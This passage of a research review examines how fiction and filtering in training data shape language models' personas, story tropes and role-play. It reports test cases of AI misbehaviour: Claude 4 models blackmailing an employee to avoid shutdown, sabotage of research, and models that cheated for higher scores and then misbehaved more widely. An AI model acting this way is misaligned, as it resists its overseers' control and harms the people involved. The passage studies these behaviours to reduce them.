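The training data had little effect on general personality. Tice and colleagues gave the base models about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five personality traits and on three darker traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The Big Five scores barely differed. The model trained on documents about good AI scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the model trained on the original text. The model trained with AI text removed scored higher on the dark traits, probably because its training text included so little about how an AI might behave that its answers were closer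 to random.

### Fiction compared with other documents

Tice and colleagues also tested two sets of stories separately, and both reduced misaligned choices far less than the synthetic documents from the main experiment. For one model, they added 5,219 texts based on out-of-copyright stories with a kind AI written in, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. For another, they added 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special marker and never described as an AI. They added both sets during midtraining, to models whose training text had already been filtered with the AI blocklist.

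The rewritten classics came to 881 million tokens, more than the roughly 500 million in the main midtraining documents, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the words in fiction describe plot, scenery and other characters. The average lengths support this, at about 169,000 tokens for the rewritten texts, 12,000 for the new stories and 740 for the synthetic documents. The synthetic documents also described the same kinds of dilemma as the test, and the stories mostly did not, so the comparison favoured the synthetic documents.

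The model trained on the stories about the unnamed being did modestly better in one case. When the prompt told it that it was this being, it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the original text. A companion report, *Special Persona Training*, calls the results "mildly positive". Some or all of the improvement could come from the blocklist, though, since removing text about AI had already lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 31%.

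Anthropic got better results from fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test scenario where the model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers attribute the blackmail to Claude's safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their account, the model was in an unfamiliar situation, so it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might behave. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

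To change these expectations, they generated stories in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories were not about blackmail. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat data led to significantly less misconduct than training on the chat data alone.

Kutasov and colleagues then combined a larger set of stories with documents that discuss the constitution directly, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That result doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents. In a more useful comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to a fixed set of documents made misconduct 1.3 to 3 times rarer than training on the documents alone. Many of these stories narrate the AI's thoughts as it sets a boundary or stays calm in a difficult conversation.

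Several differences could explain why stories worked for Anthropic and not for Tice and colleagues. Claude is a much more capable model, and Tice and colleagues suspect that theirs was too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's stories were also shorter, at about 2,500 tokens each, and centred on the AI. The 30 million tokens were added to the existing training text, so some of the benefit may have come from having more text.

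Every story in these tests was written to include a well-behaved character, either an AI or some other being, as a role model. Neither group tested ordinary fiction, which presumably makes up most of the fiction that a web filter removes. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what made their stories work, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. Fiction was not essential, since training on about 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma reduced the average misconduct rate on three tests from 22% to about 1%.

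AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* objects that one more story is a "drop in the ocean" among thousands about good and bad AIs and millions about people. That seems right for a single story in a web corpus, but it applies less to Anthropic's stories, which were concentrated in a batch late in training. A filter is between these two cases, because it removes many stories at once but leaves the rest diluted among other text.

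### Does the effect survive post-training?

Tice and colleagues gave their four main models identical post-training with about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the original text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about good AI. The benefit of those documents therefore lasted through post-training. The harm from documents about bad AI did not last, and the model trained on them ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the original text.

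An earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that harmless further training partly undid post-training, moving the models back towards the rates they had shown after midtraining. If this happens generally, two models could show the same persona at release but different ones after users adapt them.

OpenAI reports more discouraging results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, for which it tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. Documents about bad AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The effects of midtraining for good behavior did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and independent work.

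Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because Anthropic trained for harmless behaviour, which the documents also promoted, while OpenAI trained for capability. Post-training for current assistants includes a lot of capability training, so OpenAI's result is probably the better guide to whether a small change in pretraining text would still be visible in a finished reasoning model.

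Documents can also change what a model infers from later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat to get a higher score and then began to misbehave more widely. Standard safety training fixed their conduct in chat-like tests but not when they worked as agents. Training on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misbehaviour. This fits the persona hypothesis well, since cheating no longer implied a bad character. But these documents were specifically about cheating, and a general shortage of novels might have no comparable effect.

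### Keeping unpleasant text

Filters for toxic language also remove some fiction, and a model's persona includes what it refuses to say. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 9% of the Pile, the model trained on the rest scored 18% lower on measures of toxic writing and was about 1% worse at recognising toxic language.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that removing toxic text from training data can make a model harder to control later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model of about one billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, the corpus cleaned with a list of forbidden words. They then varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the total. They trained two models for each mixture.

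The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure the toxicity of each model's responses to prompts about minorities and other groups. "Steering" means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes.

| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
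| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on data that included 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model by default, but less toxic after every treatment. Li, Chen and colleagues think this is because it had formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which the treatments could suppress without disturbing much else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 25% 4chan text than from the clean model's. Under steering, the benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

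The same pattern could explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained on documents about bad AI improved so much in post-training. It might also apply to villains, abusive lovers and murderers in fiction. If so, a filter that removes dark stories would produce a base model with a milder voice but could make post-training less effective. Li, Chen and colleagues name role-play as one setting where leaving out certain text might have unintended consequences, but did not test this.

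But stories may not work like forum posts. In a novel, the narrator usually explains who made a cruel remark, why, and how the other person took it, while a 4chan post is often just the remark. That context might teach the concept more efficiently, or it might make the cruelty too small a part of the text to matter. Repeating the experiment with violent and abusive fiction in place of 4chan would show which, and each model of this size trains in less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors.

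## Tropes in the stories models write

If quality filters change the fiction a model learns from, they should also change the stories it writes. Researchers have found that different models reuse the same plots, settings and names, but their studies did not compare models trained with different filters. The best evidence suggests that the repetition comes from post-training rather than from the web text the models all learned from.

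### Repeated plots

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's answer and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, and 16 continuations used a bakery as a landmark.

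To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues divided stories into short segments. For each segment, they cut the story off at every point before it, had a model write 20 continuations from each cut, and counted how many contained an event similar to the one in the segment. The segment's score is the average of −ln p across the cuts, weighted toward earlier ones, where p is the fraction of continuations with a similar event. An event that appears in half of the continuations at every cut scores 0.7, and one that never appears scores 13.8.

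In a test of 50 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 television plots, the human versions scored far higher than those by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3. When GPT-4 instead of LLaMA-3 wrote the continuations used to score LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while the gap between LLaMA-3 and human writers was more than 6 points. GPT-4 therefore invented LLaMA-3's plot events almost as often as LLaMA-3 did.

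A model can also write less predictable plots than it usually does. In one trial, Xu and colleagues built a GPT-4 story piece by piece, each time keeping the most unusual of 100 candidates. This raised the score by 5.3 points, though a human story from the same prompt still scored higher on a stricter version of the test. So a lack of unusual stories in the training data can't fully explain why models' plots are predictable.

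Newer models show similar habits in much longer stories. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used 10,272 published short stories from Books3. A Gemini model inferred a writing prompt from each, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote stories from these prompts. A language model then answered 304 questions about every story. The table gives some of the largest differences.

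| Feature of the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

Tropes also vary by model. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, and Gemini 3 Flash gave 88% of its stories a bleak, oppressive setting.

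Training on web text selected by an educational filter might lead models to write narrators who explain the theme, since the filter probably keeps more stories with a stated moral. But post-training might have the same effect by rewarding clear, complete answers.

Some of the likeness between models comes from giving them the same prompt. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, reanalysed 51,240 of the StoryScope stories using 213 of the features. The study compares the average distance between two models' stories when they had the same prompt (D_same) with the distance when they had different prompts on similar subjects (D_matched):

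index = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

The index was 0.41, so stories from the same prompt were 41% closer together than the baseline. Leaving out the features most related to each prompt hardly changed the index, but this removed only about two features per prompt. Sedaghat Payam cautions that the index depends on the chosen baseline and does not measure a tendency independent of the prompt.

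### Atmosphere and action

Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, compared how models and human authors describe places. They gave GPT-4.1, LLaMA 3.3, Mistral 3.2 and Gemma 3 the first sentences of 1,000 English and 1,000 German works of public-domain fiction, and had every model write a four-chapter story from each opening, for a total of 8,000 stories. A classifier then assigned each sentence to one of five categories, including action space, which characters move through and use, and perceived space, which conveys mood through the senses.

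An example uses the opening of Frank Norris's *McTeague*, in which a dentist eats his Sunday dinner at a coffee-joint. In the novel, he buys a pitcher of beer on the way back to his office, fills his stove and falls asleep. In GPT-4.1's version, he stays at the table under a "sullen, unpolished grey" sky while the narrator describes the light, the smells and the other customers.

In the first 15 sentences, perceived space made up about 19% of the human text in both languages, but 47% of GPT-4.1's English text and 38% of its German text. In English, all four models used more perceived space than human authors in every part of the story. In German, only GPT-4.1 stayed clearly above the human level over the whole story, and LLaMA 3.3 fell below it. The models used less action space than human authors, and this gap was larger in German than in English.

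Rohrbacher and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour atmospheric prose because human raters like it. If most of those ratings were of English text, that might also explain the weaker effect in German, but so might differences in the pretraining data. The comparison is imperfect because the human books date from 1780 to 1940 and their sentences averaged 25 to 27 words, compared with 11 to 17 for the models. The classifier also gives each sentence one label, so a long sentence with both action and atmosphere counts as only one.

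Most of these books come from Project Gutenberg, which most models learn from. Even so, these four models evidently divide their sentences between action and atmosphere differently from the novels in Project Gutenberg.

### Elias and the lighthouse

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), a study of stories by GPT-4o mini, explains formulaic plots by suggesting that a model trained on self-published novels and Hallmark film scripts would probably follow their plots rather than Homer's. Testing this conjecture about pretraining data requires counting the same trope in both the stories and the training text.

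Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked at recurring names, jobs and places in stories written by language models. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small Olmo model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

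The researchers then counted these words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the fiction that a classifier picked out of Olmo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
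| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Neither web frequency nor the quality filter can easily explain the lighthouses in models' stories. The pretraining column describes text that Olmo 3 learned from, which had already been filtered, and "lighthouse" is slightly rarer there than in published novels. The classifier mistook some nonfiction for fiction, which could have lowered the rates, but they are just as low in the novels, which contain no such mistakes. These rates are averages over all fiction, though, so they don't rule out that a bare request for a story leads a model to draw on a small group of web pages where lighthouses are much more common.

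Post-training data comes closer to explaining these tropes. Of its 78,958 stories, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. The proportion was 3.0% among example answers, 8.0% among the preferred answers in pairs of better and worse ones, and 10.9% in the material for reinforcement learning. But most of these stories had no lighthouse or Elias. Many were fan fiction about cartoons and video games, and some were sexual. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the gentler stories as the safest choice. They did not test this, and the training data of the other three models is not public.

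"Elara" may have come from other language models. The name almost never appears in the novels, but occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training stories. About three-quarters of those stories derive from WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT, so language models probably wrote many of them. If so, a name that one model uses often could pass to the next through synthetic data, even if it was never common on the web.

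### One model before and after post-training

Word counts show what a model could have learned, but not when. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with three versions that had gone through one, two or all three stages of post-training. The stages used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. All four versions had the same pretraining, so filtering cannot account for differences between them.

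The researchers used three sets of human stories: 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019; 230 that recruited writers produced from prompts in workshops; and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can post. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, and had every version of the model write five continuations from each cut. They compared these with the original endings in three ways:

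- **Theme.** The researchers used an embedding model to measure the distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences. They divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is high when a story lingers on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when it moves in even steps.
- **Emotion.** A classifier gave each sentence its strongest emotion. The researchers added up the sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity, which they treat as the main sources of narrative tension, and counted neutral sentences separately.
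- **Style.** Another embedding model represented how sentences were written, independently of their content. The researchers measured how much style varied from story to story and how far it was from the human style.

The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human ending | Base model | After example answers | After answer pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
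| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The base model wrote tenser and more erratic prose than the human authors, but after post-training its stories had half as much tension as the human originals and about half as much variety of style. The average shift in subject from one sentence to the next was slightly larger than in the human endings, but the shifts varied less. Some emotions faded, though sadness and warmth were about as common as in the human endings.

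The base model's excess of tension is the clearest sign here that pretraining data may have affected the stories. Li, Zhu and colleagues think it probably reflects too many emotionally intense genres on the web. Filtering could have added to this, because a classifier much like DCLM-fasttext selected Olmo 3's web pages. However, the researchers did not compare base models trained on differently filtered text.

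Post-training also removed most of the difference between the model's continuations of literary and amateur stories. Tense sentences made up 41.0% of the human *New Yorker* endings, 26.5% of the workshop endings and 23.2% of the StoryStar ones. The contrast was larger in the base model's endings, at 79.2%, 44.9% and 33.4%. In the finished model, all three figures were between 17% and 21%. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories were also closer in style to amateur fiction than to the originals. The base model had responded strongly to the source of the story, but a reader who saw only the finished model might conclude that filtering had left it with too little literary fiction.

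The fall in stylistic variety is partly due to the prompt. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the others were also told to continue it in the same voice. With similar instructions, the base model's variation in style on the *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 times in a separate, matched comparison, where the finished model's figure was 0.37. Instructions alone therefore produced most of the drop. They had much less effect on tension, which fell from 79% to 69%, and made the theme slightly more uneven.

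The drop in tension is also the most consistent result across other models. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 on the same three sets of stories, and tension fell in all nine comparisons. Variation in style fell sharply for Gemma but rose for Llama on both sets of amateur stories. No readers judged the continuations, so the study doesn't show whether the flatter ones were less enjoyable. It also didn't test genre fiction such as romance or fantasy.

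### Novels that models remember

Models have also memorised parts of some popular novels, which gives another way to trace fiction to its source. For *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Soni and colleagues took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, removed the only name in each passage, and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. The passages contain almost no clues to the missing name. One of the researchers tried the task and got none right, and always answering "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time.

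GPT-4 was right on 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. It averaged 24% both for novels published before 1923 and for science fiction and fantasy, but only 2.9% for romance, 2.6% for Pulitzer nominees and 1.7% for novels by Black authors. GPT-4 therefore didn't remember genre fiction consistently better or worse than literary fiction, since it scored about equally low on romance and Pulitzer nominees.

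How often a book's text appears on the web explains much of this for old books and less for new ones. Chang and colleagues searched the web for phrases from each book and compared the number of results with GPT-4's accuracy. In Google searches, the rank correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. They suspect that popularity increases both the search results and the accuracy, because a popular book also appears in more libraries, book collections and quotations. GPT-4 could have learned the book from any of these.

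*Fifty Shades of Grey*, which began as fan fiction, can be traced to a particular corpus. BERT, whose training data is known, got 13% of the novel's names right but almost none from the other top-scoring books. Chang and colleagues then found the novel in BookCorpus, which is part of that data. This is firmer evidence than GPT-3's output about the Omegaverse, which doesn't identify a particular book or corpus.

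Memorised books can influence what a model produces for other text. When GPT-4 guessed a name wrongly, it was about four times as likely to give one associated with the best-remembered books as one associated with the least-remembered. But if famous novels supplied the stock names in Hamilton and Mimno's stories, we would expect those names to include Alice and Harry, not Elara.

A model could also learn tropes without memorising any one book. It could learn the conventions of romance very well from the thousands of romance books in BookCorpus, and deduplication would not remove those conventions from the data.

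### Training on one author's books

Further training after pretraining can change a model's prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a detailed description of what should happen. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors among the 50, using that author's complete works.

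The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives the chance that a reader chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompting alone are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
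| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a similar reversal. Experts chose the AI text in 17% of cases before fine-tuning and 62% afterwards. General readers preferred the AI text both before and after.

Clichés were part of the reason trained writers disliked the excerpts from prompted models. An AI detector flagged 97% of those excerpts but only 3% of the ones from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were less likely to prefer excerpts with high detector scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none.

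These results weaken the claim that filtering permanently sets a model's literary style, because GPT-4o's pretraining data was the same in both conditions. But fine-tuning may have drawn out a style that the model had already learned in pretraining. GPT-4o had probably been trained on text by many of these authors, and Russell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuning led models to reproduce copyrighted books word for word. The amount of fine-tuning text also made little difference to readers' preferences, as one would expect if the model had already learned the style. Repeating the experiment on a model trained without these authors' work would show how much of the style fine-tuning can teach by itself.

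The experiment tested only prose, because the instructions specified what happened in each excerpt. A model that can imitate Margaret Atwood's sentences on request might still write about Elias in a lighthouse when the prompt doesn't specify a plot. The two conditions also differed in more than fine-tuning, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 20 more authors.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

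A trope that many models share could come from any of five causes, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Web frequency | How many pretraining stories contain the trope, for example by removing half of the lighthouse stories | The filter, the amount of fiction and all later training |
| Quality filter | The filter applied to one crawl | The amount of training text, the model's size and the story openings |
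| Synthetic data | Whether people or language models wrote the stories used in training | The number, length and subjects of those stories |
| Post-training | The stage of post-training | The base model and the exact prompt |
| Prompt | The wording and detail of the request | The finished model and its sampling settings |

*Narrative Flattening* comes closest to the post-training experiment, and it covers part of the prompt experiment by testing instructions on the base model. Hamilton and Mimno provide counts relevant to web frequency and synthetic data, but they did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories.

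The filter experiment should include both base and post-trained models, because filtering and post-training can interact. Suppose one filter leaves a base model slightly more likely to name a character Elias than Thomas, and another makes Thomas slightly more likely. The difference might be too small to notice in the base models' stories. But if post-training strongly favours whichever name is already more likely, the finished models could differ a lot. Small models would be enough for a first attempt, since the stories don't have to be good to count their names, jobs and settings.

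## Role-play

In role-play, a user asks a model to speak as a particular character, often through a long conversation. A lack of fiction in the pretraining data seems especially likely to matter here, because the model needs to know who the character is and how such a person talks. But most tests use models that have already been trained as assistants and describe the character fully in the prompt, which can hide gaps in what the model learned from pretraining.

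### What the tests measure

The most basic requirement of role-play is to stay in character. In a scene reproduced in *ACTOR* (2026), a small Qwen model playing a man called Tommaso addressed Tommaso by name. It then had both characters describe a handshake in almost the same words. These errors look like a small model's failure to keep track of who is speaking, which training on more novels might not fix.

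Tests also cover knowledge of the character's world, including what the character cannot know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes that each contained a fact hidden from the character, and paired each with a scene that differed only in that fact. Across 11 open models, characters used information from speech they could not hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, though most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. In two models that otherwise avoided this error, changing only the layout of the scene or the character description raised the rate from under 10 points to over 60. A shortage of fiction in the training data can't explain a failure that depends on the layout of the prompt.

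Other criteria are whether the speech suits the character and whether the model will play unpleasant people. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes an undead king, Lord Malachar, who must stay menacing and reject all offers of friendship. The model fails if it makes him helpful or sympathetic, as post-training teaches assistants to be.

### CoSER

In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests. They used a language model to extract 29,798 conversations and profiles of 17,966 characters from 771 of the top 1,000 books on a Goodreads list of the best books ever.

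In the test, one model plays every character in a scene in turn. It receives the setting, the profiles and the characters' motives, but not the book's dialogue. Another model chooses the next speaker, and the scene runs for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original dialogue, lists the flaws and rates each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

score = 100 − 5 × (sum of the flaw ratings) + 1.5 × (number of messages)

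The last term compensates for the extra flaws in longer scenes. GPT-4o repeats this for four qualities: how human the characters seem, how well they match their profiles, how naturally the story develops, and how closely their reactions follow the book. The table shows six models' averages across these qualities, next to ratings by human annotators on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | GPT-4o's score | Human rating |
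|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 3.6 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 6.2 |
| CoSER 70B | 59.1 | 6.8 |

Wang, Wang and colleagues made the CoSER models by further training post-trained Llama 3.1 models on dialogue from 90% of the books. This raised the scores GPT-4o gave the models by about 3.5 points for both sizes. The models also did well on scenes from books left out of that training, so they had learned something about how characters in novels talk as well as facts about particular characters.

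Higgs, a version of Llama 3 70B trained on synthetic dialogue, scored 54.7, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.5. Wang, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that real dialogue matters, but the difference is small and the models are based on different versions of Llama.

*AdaMARP* (2026) reports the opposite effect for another model. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CoSER's data or similar collections generally lowered its role-play scores on a different test. Whether extra fiction helps may therefore depend on the starting model, the test or both.

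GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge. It ranked itself first, while the annotators ranked it well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and CoSER 70B. Its scores matched human preferences between models 69% of the time, compared with 75% for BLEU, a simple measure of how many word sequences a text shares with the original dialogue.

CoSER is a poor test of the effects of web filtering because its books are famous. A model could learn about their characters from reviews, study guides and encyclopaedia articles even if a filter removed every page of the novels.

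### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, used CoSER's scenes to test whether models can play bad people. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels and chose 200 from each. The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor and supplied the character's profile and the scene. A language model then listed inconsistencies with the profile and deducted 1 to 5 points for each. A character's score is

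S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total deducted, M the largest single deduction and T the number of times the character speaks.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop occurs from flawed but good characters to egoists, so the difficulty begins with selfishness and increases only slightly with outright malice.

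In one scored scene, for example, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a paranoid demon king. In the book, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of other women, and he refuses because she is his brother's wife.

GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote a tense battle of wits. The judge took four points from Maeve for recklessly impersonating Erawan's brother, and four from Erawan for admitting that he was bored. Each character gets 2.6 by the formula, before the bonus for length.

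Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, wrote a shouting match. Maeve lost five points for giving away the location of a key too easily and three for snarling with rage. Erawan lost four for revealing family history and four for shoving and grabbing. Before the bonus, Maeve scored 0.5 and Erawan 0.6.

The characters in Claude's scene failed because they told each other secrets and lost their tempers. The model does not seem to have lacked knowledge. Its Erawan talked about his brother Orcus, a detail that came either from the supplied text or from what the model had learned about the books.

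Yi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty playing villains to safety training, which discourages deception and manipulation. As evidence, they found that villains described as hypocritical, deceitful or selfish received some of the largest penalties. Openly violent villains could be much easier to play. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29, compared with 3.88 for the murderer in *The Alienist*. The Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-aligned, also ranked much lower on villains than on general chat.

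Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. Villains described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than the 3.39 for manipulative ones, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would discourage loyalty. Qwen3-Max (2.33) and DeepSeek-V3 (2.41) also played villains worse than every Claude model tested (2.48 to 2.56). Deceit may simply be harder to write than anger, because the model has to keep track of what a character is hiding.

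Villains may also be rare in fiction. They made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 character portrayals in the full dataset, so a model might have learned less about them even from unfiltered novels. Yi and colleagues did not test base models, which might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

### Known and invented characters

A follow-up study, *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared 109 characters from well-known films and series with 102 newly invented ones. Each character had a profile of about 600 words. Five models played the characters in interviews, which were scored from 1 to 5, and in scenes, which were scored on three of CoSER's four measures.

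A character's fame made little difference to its score. In the interviews, known characters scored at most 0.07 points higher than invented ones. In the scenes, invented characters scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than known ones, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than moral ones in the scenes, and this difference was significant for all five models.

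The interview test may exaggerate the problem with villains, because one of its five criteria is "Toxicity Control", and a faithful portrayal of a cruel person could lose points on it. The scene test has no such criterion. Human raters also gave immoral characters lower marks in the scenes, by 0.5 points out of 5 for one model and 0.2 for another, though only one person rated each sample.

Jun and colleagues also rewrote moral characters as immoral ones, which cut the largest Qwen model's score from 38.1 to 15.9. But the same model scored 29.7 on characters who were immoral from the start. Something besides immorality must therefore have made the rewritten characters harder to play, perhaps that they no longer suited their scenes.

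### One model at three stages of post-training

The best evidence on the cause comes from Jun and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3.1 after each stage of post-training. The "fidelity" part of the score measures how well a character matches the profile.

| After training on | Moral, overall | Immoral, overall | Gap | Moral, fidelity | Immoral, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
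| Pairs of better and worse answers | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 20.3 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

Training on answer pairs nearly halved fidelity for immoral characters and slightly raised it for moral ones. A web filter can't explain this change because it happened after pretraining. But a gap of 4.5 points between the two groups already existed after the first stage, and that gap could come from the example answers, the pretraining text or the difficulty of the scenes.

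Jun and colleagues then improved the villains without any further training. At each step, they calculated the model's scores for possible next words twice, once with the full profile (z_full) and once with most of the immoral parts removed (z_clean). They chose words using

z = z_full + (z_full − z_clean)

This favours words that the immoral parts of the profile make more likely. For the small model Qwen3-8B, fidelity for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4, slightly above the figure for moral characters. For Mistral Small, it rose from 15.8 to 24.4. The models could evidently produce much more villainous behaviour than they normally did, so pretraining had not left them incapable of it.

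Questionnaire answers also suggest that models have learned how bad people think. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 answered a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters, including a fanatical preacher obsessed with purity. Their answers consistently gave little weight to care and fairness. Filling in a questionnaire is much easier than sustaining a scene, though.

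### Little-read novels

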